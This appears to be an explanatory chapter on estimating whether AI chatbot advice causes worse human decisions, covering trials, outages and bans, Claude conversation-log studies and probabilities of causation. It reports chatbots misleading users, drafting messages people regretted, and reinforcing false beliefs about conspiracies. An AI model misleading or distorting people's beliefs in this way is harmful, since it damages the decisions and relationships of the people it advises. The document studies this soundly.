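The trial provides strong evidence that the chatbot changed decisions, but almost none about whether it made them worse. With 5,828 offers, a drop of 4.6 percentage points means about 270 fewer visits ended in a prescription. Doctors in China often overprescribe, but nobody knows how many of those patients needed the drug. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, which is mildly reassuring, although the result is borderline and people may stay away for other reasons. To count mistakes, independent doctors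 would have to judge each decision from the records without knowing who had access to the chatbot.

The trial also shows that what people say about following advice can differ from what they do. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's recommendations, compared with about 90% of those without it. Yet hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the two groups in whether patients bought the prescribed medicines or completed the tests. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the survey and the records do not cover quite the same people, but the gap is a reason for caution about studies that rely on self-reports.

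### Following advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that relied on such reports, conducted by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British public, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight in nine discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The others, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest.

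Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. Their well-being, measured by combining several questionnaires, was no better than that of the control group, who had discussed a hobby. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because hobbies are more cheerful to talk about than problems.

Everyone in this trial talked to GPT-4o, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about a hobby. Comparing the two groups separates any benefit of the advice from the pleasure of a friendly chat. But the trial had no group that talked to a friend or to no one, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o's advice was better than none. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither conversation had much lasting effect. This is uncertain, because something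 else in those weeks, such as the weather, could have changed everyone's mood and hidden an effect.

The 75.6% figure is even harder to interpret, because some people who reported following the advice will have already planned to do what it suggested. The chatbot's suggestions also depend on what people tell it, so it is likely to recommend a plan that someone hints at.

The judge in Wisconsin happened to match the score almost exactly as often, but the researchers there also knew that the rate without the score was 69.9%. The British trial didn't measure how many participants would have done what GPT-4o suggested without hearing it. If 70% would have, the advice raised the share by about 6 points, but if only 20% would have, it raised the share by about 56.

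The control group doesn't show what people would have done without AI advice, because GPT-4o also gave that group advice, about hobbies, and 59.5% said they had followed it. The 16-point difference between the groups is an effect of the random assignment, but it shows only that people report following advice about their problems more often than advice about their hobbies. It doesn't show that 16% of them acted differently because of the AI.

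Researchers could find the missing number much as the court staff did. Before the conversation, participants answered 16 questions about the area of life they had chosen. A separate group could answer the same questions, and GPT-4o could use their answers to write advice that they never see. The researchers could later ask these people what they had done. The share who happened to act in line with the unseen advice would correspond to the 69.9%.

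Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think is expected. People who reported following the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true of people who had talked about hobbies. This is most likely because people who were ready to make changes both acted on suggestions and felt better.

The researchers randomly chose which participants' personal details and questionnaire answers to give GPT-4o, so the effect on following has a causal interpretation. Giving it this information raised reported following from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up was higher by 0.05 on the researchers' scale. The random assignment is not a sound instrumental variable for the effect of following advice on well-being, because the personal details changed the advice itself, and better advice could help people in ways other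 than making them more likely to follow it. Dividing 0.05 by 0.041 gives an unbelievable gain of about 1.2, more than ten times the observed gap between people who followed the advice and people who didn't. A rise of 4 points is also too small and uncertain to divide by safely.

Experiments that include a group without advice and record what people do can show a much smaller effect of advice than self-reports suggest. In the charitable-giving experiment described earlier, from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, advice did not change what people did, though giving to charity is very different from dealing with a problem at work.

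### When one person's advice affects another's decision

All these analyses assume that giving advice about one person doesn't affect decisions about anyone else. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the score. After a few months of seeing the printouts, the judge might have started weighing the formula's factors in every case. The control group would then no longer show what the judge would have done without the score, and the trial would underestimate the score's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this problem by analysing only first arrests, and they cite earlier checks that found no sign of it.

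Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether doctors carried the chatbot's advice over to patients without access to it. They randomly chose 62 of the 179 doctors to see only patients without access. These patients received much the same care as patients without access who saw the other 117 doctors, so the advice apparently did not carry over.

The trial lasted a month, and patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve visits to those 117 doctors. This is good evidence about the effects of that level of use over a month. If half of all patients arrived with similar advice for years, doctors might change how they treat everyone, and a comparison between patients of the same doctor would miss that change.

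### Harms too rare to show up

A trial of a few thousand people can miss even a fairly common harm. In the British trial, between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups. The control group had only about 250 people, though, so the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed 20 extra cases per 1,000 people caused by the advice.

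Such trials are far too small to detect rare disasters. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people with some symptom normally stay at home when they urgently need treatment, and a chatbot raises this to 2 in 10,000. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 17% of the people offered the chatbot used it, as in the Chinese hospital, the trial would need nearly 6 million in each group. But 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, and one extra case per 10,000 of them would be 23,000 people.

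Precautions make harms rarer still. In the British trial, a second AI model checked each of GPT-4o's messages, and the software replaced any flagged as harmful before participants saw them. The researchers later estimated that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Using the filter was clearly right, but it means the trial cannot show what people do after reading such messages. Ordinary chatbot users may not have the same protection.

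### The ethics of withholding help

A trial needs a group that doesn't get the advice, which is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps, as was the case in the Wisconsin trial. The judge heard every case and could ignore the score, and people in the control group got the same kind of hearing they would have had before the score existed.

Withholding a chatbot is harder to justify when people may be in danger. The man in Japan who called an ambulance after consulting a chatbot about his chest pain might have waited longer in a control group without one. A milder approach is to offer a chatbot to some people and let everyone else use whatever they like, as the Chinese hospital did. But then many people ignore the offer and others use a different chatbot, so the trial must be larger, and it is less clear what the chatbot is being compared with.

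Ethics also limits who can take part. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single conversation with members of the general public, partly for safety reasons. The most serious concerns, however, are about people in crisis and people who talk to a chatbot intensively. Bad advice may harm these groups most, but researchers can hardly assign someone in crisis to months of conversation with a chatbot.

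## Estimating the effect when nothing was randomised

Most people who decide badly after reading AI advice are not in a trial, so researchers have to study them through existing records, such as case files, trading data, surveys and chatbot logs. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, including ones too dangerous to experiment on. But nobody chose at random who got the advice, so people who got it may differ from people who didn't.

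### Who asks for advice

People often ask for advice because they are unsure, and unsure people make more mistakes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are unsure about a decision and get it wrong 40% of the time, while the other 600 are confident and get it wrong 10% of the time. Some of the 1,000 consult a chatbot, but its advice changes nobody's decision.

| | Users | Wrong decisions | Non-users | Wrong decisions |
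|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Confident | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |

Users go wrong more than twice as often as non-users, even though the advice is harmless. Even helpful advice could look harmful in this comparison. If the chatbot cut the error rate of its unsure users from 40% to 30%, users as a whole would still go wrong 25% of the time, which is more often than non-users.

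Illness can bias the estimate in the same way, because people with worse or stranger symptoms have more reason to ask and may be harder to advise. Other people ask when they have nearly made up their minds. Someone about to sell her shares may ask a chatbot whether now is a good time, then sell as she would have anyway. The bias can also run the other way, and bad advice may look harmless if careful people are the ones who check with a chatbot.

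People who choose AI advice may also respond to it differently. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, but 197 of the 457 analysed got the other. The AI's support was better only for those who had chosen it. Even an accurate estimate of how advice affects the people who choose it could therefore be wrong for everyone else.

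### Adjusting for recorded differences

The usual remedy is to compare users with non-users who look the same in the records. In the table, the difference disappears when we compare unsure users with unsure non-users and confident users with confident non-users.

Ben-Michael and colleagues set out two conditions for estimating the effect without randomisation. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone got the advice must be unrelated to what they would have decided with or without it. Each such group must also include some people who got the advice and some who didn't. Random assignment guarantees both conditions in a trial like the one in Dane County, but elsewhere researchers have to assume the first because they can't confirm it from the data.

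That assumption is strong, because records rarely show how unsure someone was. Suppose researchers gave everyone in the example a questionnaire that correctly sorted 80% of the unsure people and 80% of the confident ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to who used the chatbot, adjusting for the answers would shrink the gap between users and non-users only from 17.5 percentage points to about 13, even though the true effect is zero.

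The questionnaire would also have to come before the advice. A chatbot can make people more confident, so adjusting for how confident they felt afterwards could remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

### A child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool, much simpler than today's AI, that used public records to score each call's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

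A cut-off like this offers one way to estimate the effect of advice. Calls scoring 17 and 18 should be very similar, but only those scoring 18 get the label, so a jump in investigations between them is probably due to the label. This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can nudge a score across it. In Allegheny County the approval rule started at the same score, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the label and the rule. The 20-step scale is also rather coarse, and the result would be weak evidence about calls far from the cut-off.

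De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied a rarer case, in which a fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the ones shown on screen. This came close to an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which would have been unethical in this setting.

Workers seem to have noticed many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given that label by mistake. Workers would have investigated some of these mislabelled calls anyway, so the tool misled them on fewer than 57%.

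Among calls that should have had the label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that a wrong score made no difference to these calls. But the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, which suggests that the tool made a considerable difference.

Both results could hold if the fault did not affect families at random. Zeros could lower a score only if they replaced a family's actual history, and workers could still read that history in the county's records. The worst errors may therefore have affected families whose risk was easy to see without the tool. Some recalculated scores also included information that changed after the call, which could make workers look better at spotting errors than they were.

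The hotline workers had also done the job without a score before 2016, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom has neither that experience nor a second set of records. Even trained people don't catch every kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of mistakes in sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

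### Outages, bans and rollouts

When a chatbot goes down, careful and careless users lose access at the same time. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same times on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, so some were apparently using ChatGPT to decide what to trade.

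This design requires that whatever caused the outage did not also affect trading. Dramatic news could affect trading and also send so many people to the chatbot that it fails. He found similar results after leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements. A team at Singapore Management University found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% during outages, and also checked news sources to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

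There is some evidence that investors follow what ChatGPT tells them. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades began to match a measure of AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the match weakened during outages.

It is harder to tell whether the advice makes private investors' decisions worse. One study found that when ChatGPT was available, prices tended to move with private investors' selling for a few minutes and then reverse over the following days, a sign of overreaction. The pattern disappeared during outages, although several of the estimates are only borderline significant. The study had no data on individual accounts, so it could not check whether the investors who overreacted were the ones who had used ChatGPT.

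During a ChatGPT outage, some investors will switch to another chatbot, so the fall in trading understates the effect of AI advice in general. Others may wait an hour and ask then, so part of the fall may be trades that were only delayed.

A ban lasts longer. On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal over this period, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of wrong decisions fell from 20% to 17% in Italy during a ban, and from 22% to 21% in France. The estimated effect of the ban is the extra fall in Italy:

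(17 − 20) − (21 − 22) = −2 percentage points

France and Italy can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the ban. If the ban affected only chatbot users, and they made up 10% of Italians, dividing the overall effect by 10%, as in the Chinese hospital trial, gives an effect of −20 points among users.

A closer comparison group makes the assumption easier to believe. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so news about a company would reach both groups. While ChatGPT was banned in Italy, the analysts there issued fewer forecasts. This suggests that they had relied on ChatGPT, but not whether it had made their forecasts better or worse.

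Companies sometimes create similar comparisons by launching a tool in one place before another. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this gap to estimate the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Access changed how petitions were written but not how they fared, so someone who measured only the writing might have wrongly expected different results.

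Comparing the world before and after a chatbot's launch is a much weaker method, because many other things change at the same time. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does not attribute a change in posting in 2024 and 2025 to ChatGPT. By then, search engines were summarising answers on the results page, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, but they were also showing Reddit threads more prominently, which sent more people there.

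### What conversation logs show

None of these designs records what the chatbot told a particular person, but the companies that run chatbots have that record. Sometimes it also includes what happened next, because the person came back and told the chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small model first filtered out clearly technical, factual or malicious conversations, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated how much each of these could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened.

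A conversation counted as a distorted action only if it showed that the user did something specific because of the AI, and then regretted it or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgement or values. The user had to connect the action to the AI, so "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counted, but "I made a terrible decision last week" did not. The rule also excluded technical advice that turned out to be wrong, and choices that users made after weighing the AI's input, even if they turned out badly.

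| | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted action | 0.018% | 270 |
| Distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |

In a typical case of distorted action, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. In some cases of distorted belief, people came to believe that others were conspiring against them and acted on that belief.

These are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software, so the share among conversations about personal decisions must be higher. The rates are also not shares of wrong decisions, because the rule leaves out many ordinary mistakes, such as when someone chooses the wrong pension after bad advice and never mentions it again.

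Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound. Someone who follows advice and regrets it a month later may never tell the chatbot, or may do so in a new conversation, which the analysis could not connect to the old one. Others never realise anything went wrong, and most of those with distorted beliefs went on believing them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of distorted belief got a thumbs-up more often than average, so complaints are a poor way to find people who are happy with bad advice.

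But the counts could also be too high. The researchers checked the test for distorted actions against only a handful of real examples. About 13,000 conversations had a moderate or severe rating for potential action distortion, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 130 of the 270 cases.

Users may also be wrong about the cause. Someone whose message ended a relationship has a reason to blame whoever drafted it, but might have sent something just as bad without help. Suppose 10,000 people decide badly after advice, and the advice misled 1,000 of them. If half of those 1,000 blame the chatbot, and so do 10% of the other 9,000, there will be 500 + 900 = 1,400 complaints, which is more than the number of people misled. A count of complaints is therefore a lower bound on that number only if few enough people blame the chatbot wrongly, which we can't tell from the logs.

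The logs also don't record how often people regret following advice from friends, so Claude's rate of regretted messages could be higher or lower than the rate for friends.

Estimates depend heavily on who provides the conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share showing signs of distorted belief reached about 1% in the summer of 2025, some twenty times the rate in the December sample, though part of the gap may reflect the different dates. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used an even more selective sample of 19 people who came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Journalists had confirmed the events in some of their logs. Such logs can show in detail how a belief developed, and may be useful as evidence in court, but 19 volunteers can't show how common the problem is.

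### Whether people know what influenced them

The reliability of surveys and complaints depends on how well people know their own reasons. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 Americans who rated four products from Amazon three times: after reading the description, after seeing either an AI summary of the reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after seeing the other. The researchers could therefore compare how far each source moved the ratings with how helpful people said it was.

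In about 67% of cases, people ranked the more influential source higher. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more, and in only about 5% they did the opposite. This suggests that people give AI too little credit for changing their minds. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they asked which source was helpful, not which was influential. A person could know that a summary had swayed her and still find the reviews more useful.

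People do notice AI influence in some settings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested an AI that used participants' personal information in its arguments. Participants recognised this and reported feeling more influenced, but the AI still changed how they ranked their options. Those who rated their own expertise lower reported more influence and were in fact easier to influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants who received a recommended treatment were more likely than those who received other kinds of AI advice to say that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. Their answers therefore at least partly reflected the advice they received.

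Research on decisions without AI suggests that people can report fairly well what influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several features and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for earlier research.

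But people can know what usually matters to them without knowing whether one piece of advice changed one decision. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* recalls an argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people can explain their behaviour correctly without introspection, by observing it and guessing, much as an outsider would. Someone who did what a chatbot recommended may guess that it persuaded her. She will often be right, but she will be wrong if she was going to do the same thing anyway, and those are the cases researchers need to identify.

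She can only say what she would have done without the chatbot by predicting her own behaviour in a situation that never happened. People can be bad at this even in small matters. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, but an email's urgency did not predict whether they wanted help with it.

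## The probability that one particular mistake was due to the advice

Someone who decided badly after reading AI advice often can't say what she would have done without it, and nobody can rerun her decision to find out. Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of people like her, who got the advice and made the same mistake, would have avoided it without the advice. That share is called the probability of necessity. In the notation used at the start, it is the probability that W(0) = 0, given that she got the advice and W(1) = 1.

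Like any effect of advice, it needs a comparator. Here that is no advice, unless stated otherwise.

### Four measures of one effect

Take again the 1,000 people of whom 200 err without advice and 260 err with it. Those who err with advice are the *m* people it misled and the *b* people who are wrong either way, so

probability of necessity = *m* / (*m* + *b*) = *m* / 260

Suppose the advice misled 160 people and rescued 100. Four measures then give very different numbers.

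| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Net extra errors, among everyone | 60 of 1,000 (6 points) |
| Attributable fraction | Net extra errors, among errors made with advice | 60 of 260 (23%) |
| Probability of necessity | People misled, among those who err with advice | 160 of 260 (62%) |
| Probability of sufficiency | People misled, among those who would be right without advice | 160 of 800 (20%) |

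The probability of sufficiency matters to someone who would decide well without help and is considering whether to ask a chatbot, while the probability of necessity matters after a mistake has happened. If a chatbot misleads one user in 10,000 on a question that everyone would get right without it, the probability of sufficiency is 0.01% and the probability of necessity is 100%.

The attributable fraction is the easiest measure to mistake for the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call its name a misnomer because the fraction only compares two error rates. It equals the share of errors due to the advice only if people with and without advice are otherwise comparable and the advice never prevents an error.

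### What a randomised experiment can show

A randomised experiment satisfies the first assumption. As the first section showed, *m* can still be anywhere from 60, if the advice prevents no mistakes, to 260, if it prevents every mistake people would otherwise make. The probability of necessity is therefore between 23% (60/260) and 100%.

In general, if people err at rate *p*₀ without advice and *p*₁ with it, the probability of necessity is

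at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or zero if that is negative

at most (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁, or 100% if that is lower

The upper limit falls below 100% only when *p*₀ and *p*₁ add up to more than 1, because some people must then be wrong both with and without the advice. Tian and Pearl showed that tightening these limits requires more data or further assumptions.

If the advice never rescues anyone, the lower limit is the exact answer. It can also be written using the risk ratio, which is *p*₁ divided by *p*₀:

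probability of necessity = 1 − 1 / risk ratio

In the example, the risk ratio is 260/200, or 1.3, which gives 23% again. A risk ratio of 2 gives 50%. Suppose 410 people erred with advice instead of 260. At most 200 of them would have erred anyway, so the advice misled at least 210, and any one of the 410 mistakes was probably due to the advice. Some courts therefore look for a doubled risk.

This conclusion holds even if the advice rescues some people, because for each person it rescues, it must have misled one more person beyond the net rise. But according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), a risk ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50%. In the table above, the risk ratio is only 1.3, but the probability of necessity is 62%.

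### Wrong answers about films

The film questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues, on which the AI was nearly always wrong, make a good worked example. In their third study, people with no money at stake gave these answers, per 1,000:

| | Without AI | With access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 278 | 105 |
| "I don't know" | 317 | 17 |
| Wrong | 405 | 878 |

The risk ratio is 878/405, or 2.2. Of the 878 wrong answers given with AI, at least 878 − 405 = 473 (54%) would not have been wrong without it. The number is at most 595 (68%), because only 595 answers were not wrong without AI. So a wrong answer given with AI in this experiment was probably due to having access to it.

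But most of these people would not have known the right answer. Between 156 and 278 of the 878 wrong answers (18% to 32%) would have been right without AI. The minimum is 156 because 278 answers were right without AI and only 122 were not wrong with it. The AI also turned between 195 and 317 answers of "I don't know" into wrong answers. We can't tell from these totals whether it did more damage by replacing right answers or by replacing answers of "I don't know".

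These figures describe the effect of having access to the AI. People asked for its advice on about 88% of the questions. If an AI that someone doesn't consult has no effect, all the errors it caused were among the answers people gave after consulting it, so the AI also caused at least 54% of the wrong answers among those. The ranges also ignore sampling error, which matters with only about 400 people across the two groups.

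### Does advice never rescue anyone?

In the film experiment this is nearly true, since only two of the 18 stored answers seem to count as correct under the marking scheme. If everyone who saw a correct answer copied it, and 40% of them would otherwise have been wrong, the advice prevented about 40 wrong answers in every 1,000. The probability of necessity would then be about 58% instead of 54%.

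The assumption is false for everyday advice. In an earlier example, 800 people consulted a chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time. It caused 56 of them to make a mistake and prevented 96 from making one, which cut the total from 240 mistakes to 200. The attributable fraction is then −20%, and the lower limit on the probability of necessity is zero. Yet 56 of the 200 mistakes, or 28%, were due to the chatbot, even though its advice helped on average.

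Knowing what the chatbot told her helps a great deal. Of the 160 people in the example who got wrong advice, 48 would have erred anyway and 56 were misled, so the probability of necessity for a mistake made after wrong advice is 56/104, or 54%. For a mistake made after correct advice, it is zero. If a chat log shows that the advice was wrong, the probability therefore rises from 28% to 54%. Since wrong advice rarely prevents a mistake, the lower limit should be close to the true value, provided that researchers can compare her with similar people who got no advice.

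Data can sometimes refute the assumption that advice never rescues anyone. If any group of people errs less often with advice than without it, the advice must rescue some of them. Tian and Pearl give another test for researchers who have both a trial and records of ordinary life, where some people use the advice and others don't. If the advice never rescues anyone, the everyday error rate must lie between the rate when nobody has advice and the rate when everybody does. Passing either test is only weak evidence for the assumption, because advice can rescue some people while misleading a larger number.

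### Knowing more about the person

Of the 1,000 people in the first example, 200 had a confusing form of the symptom and 800 had an ordinary one. Analyzing the two groups separately narrows the range of possible values for the probability of necessity, as well as for the number of people misled.

| | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Misled | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
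| Confusing symptom | 160 | 120 | 0 to 40 | 0% to 33% |
| Ordinary symptom | 40 | 140 | 100 to 140 | 71% to 100% |
| Everyone, using the groups | 200 | 260 | 100 to 180 | 38% to 69% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 200 | 260 | 60 to 260 | 23% to 100% |

The advice probably caused the mistake when a person had an ordinary symptom, but probably didn't when the symptom was confusing. A single probability for all 260 mistakes would be wrong for both groups.

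Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a treatment lowers the overall rate of a bad outcome from 45% to 25% but raises the rate from 10% to 40% in half of the population. At least 60% of the bad outcomes under treatment would therefore not have happened without it.

Other recorded facts can also narrow the limits. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits from characteristics measured in trials and in observational studies. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, derived them using a factor through which the cause produces part of its effect. For advice, that factor might be whether the person came to believe a particular false claim.

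The probability of necessity for one woman depends on which facts about her the researchers recorded, and one more fact could change it a lot. Two honest experts with different records could therefore disagree about it. Adding facts also shrinks the group she is compared with. If she has an ordinary symptom and a sister who is a nurse, the relevant people are those who share both, and a trial will soon run out of them.

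Researchers can also narrow the range by assuming that people who would err without advice are more likely than others to err with it. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, suggest that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are often positively correlated, because the same underlying health affects both. Under this assumption, the number of people misled is no larger than it would be if erring with advice were unrelated to erring without it, so the probability of necessity is at most 1 − *p*₀.

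The table applies this to three of the experiments with wrong advice described earlier, each compared with no AI.

| | Risk ratio | Range without the assumption | Range with positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film details | 2.2 | 54% to 68% | 54% to 60% |
| Choice of fund provider | 1.8 | 45% to 97% | 45% to 64% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 1.3 | 21% to 67% | 21% to 46% |

With this assumption, most of the mistakes people made on the puzzles after wrong advice from the chatbot would have happened anyway. This is plausible, since the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones. For the fund providers, the data don't show whether the wrong advice caused most of the bad choices. The assumption could fail if, for example, a chatbot corrects a common mistake while talking well-informed people out of unusual but correct views.

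### Adding records of people who chose the advice

A trial measures the average effect across its participants, but someone who chose to consult a chatbot may differ from the average participant. Tian and Pearl show that combining trial data with records of what people do by choice can help. In their invented example, a man dies after taking a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer.

| Deaths per 1,000 | With the drug | Without the drug |
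|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Ordinary life, where patients choose | 2 | 28 |

The trial alone gives a lower limit of 2/16, or 12.5%, and the records alone make the drug look protective. Together they show that the drug caused his death. Of 2,000 patients in ordinary life, 1,000 chose the drug. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 would die if none of them took it. The 28 deaths among patients who didn't take it account for all of those. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and both deaths among its users were due to the drug.

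Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to get this result, and real data will rarely be so decisive. The method also requires the trial and the records to describe the same population. For a chatbot, researchers would need a trial with a group that gets no advice, and records showing who chooses to use the chatbot and how their decisions turn out. The health trials and chat logs described earlier each provide only part of this.

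*Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) offers two partial substitutes for a trial when none exists. One is to ask experts for the highest and lowest plausible rates in any hidden group. In Peña's invented example, somewhere between 30% and 42% of all patients would die without the treatment but survive with it. Records alone put this share between 0% and 79%, and rough expert guesses narrow it to between 15% and 65%.

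The other substitute is an imperfect measure of the hidden factor, such as the questionnaire in the previous section. Adjusting for its answers shrank the gap in error rates between chatbot users and non-users to about 13 points. Peña uses earlier results showing that, under certain conditions, this kind of adjustment moves the estimate towards the truth without overshooting. Researchers could then conclude that the chatbot raised the error rate by no more than 13 points, which limits how many people it can have misled.

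### Allowing for sampling error

The limits are calculated as if the error rates were known exactly, but a real study can only estimate them, and using many small groups biases the lower limit upward. Suppose the advice has no effect on anyone, and researchers divide people into 100 groups. By chance, about half of the groups will have a higher error rate with advice than without it. The lower limit adds up these rises but counts each fall as zero, so the advice appears to have misled people.

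Zhang and colleagues published a method in 2025 that deals with this under a margin condition. For the lower limit, the condition requires that few people belong to groups in which the treatment makes almost no difference. The method splits the data into parts, uses some of them to predict which people do worse with the treatment, and measures the size of the effect in the remaining part. Under the margin condition, the groups it is likely to misjudge are small or have tiny effects, so the mistakes have little effect on the result. The method gives a confidence interval for the probability of necessity without assuming that the treatment never rescues anyone.

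In simulations where the treatment did rescue people, the 95% confidence intervals from two older methods that make this assumption contained the true value in at most 0.1% of runs, while the new intervals contained it in at least 95%. But the new intervals also become unreliable when the margin condition fails badly.

The method was tried on a trial in which surgical patients gargled with either licorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat from a breathing tube. The question was how many of the patients who got a sore throat after gargling with sugar water would have avoided it with licorice.

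| Time of assessment | Estimated minimum | Minimum at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour after reaching recovery | 50% | 30% |
| An hour and a half after reaching recovery | 73% | 58% |
| Four hours after removal of the tube | 58% | 42% |

All three estimates are at least 50%, but only one is high enough to confidently rule out a value below 50%. The trial had complete data for 233 patients, and the upper limit was 100% every time. Using details such as the patients' weight and earlier pain narrowed the ranges by only 4% to 9%. Similar details about a chatbot user, such as age and education, might not help much more. The user's own answer, if she wrote it down before asking the chatbot, would probably help far more.

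### Should the number misled guide decisions?

The probability of necessity applies to a mistake that has already happened. Some researchers also want to use the numbers of people misled and rescued when deciding whether to offer a treatment. They count a treatment as harming a person if she does worse with it than she would have without it. Averages can hide such harm. Wu and colleagues imagine one group in which a drug saves 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, and another in which it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both, but a doctor might hesitate to give the drug to the first group.

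To justify hesitating, the argument needs a further premise, which is that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write the resulting rule as

treat if benefit > (1 + λ) × harm

Here benefit and harm are the shares of people who do better and worse with the treatment than without it, and λ is the extra weight on harm. When λ is zero, the rule follows the average effect, so the chatbot that rescued 96 people and misled 56 passes. When λ is 2, each person harmed counts as much as three who benefit. The chatbot then fails because 96 is less than 3 × 56, even though withholding it would mean 40 more mistakes.

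Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against guiding decisions this way. They point out that when outcomes are either good or bad and harm gets no extra weight, the rule gives the same answer as the average effect. If harm does get extra weight, the answer depends on the number of people harmed, which a trial can't determine without untestable assumptions.

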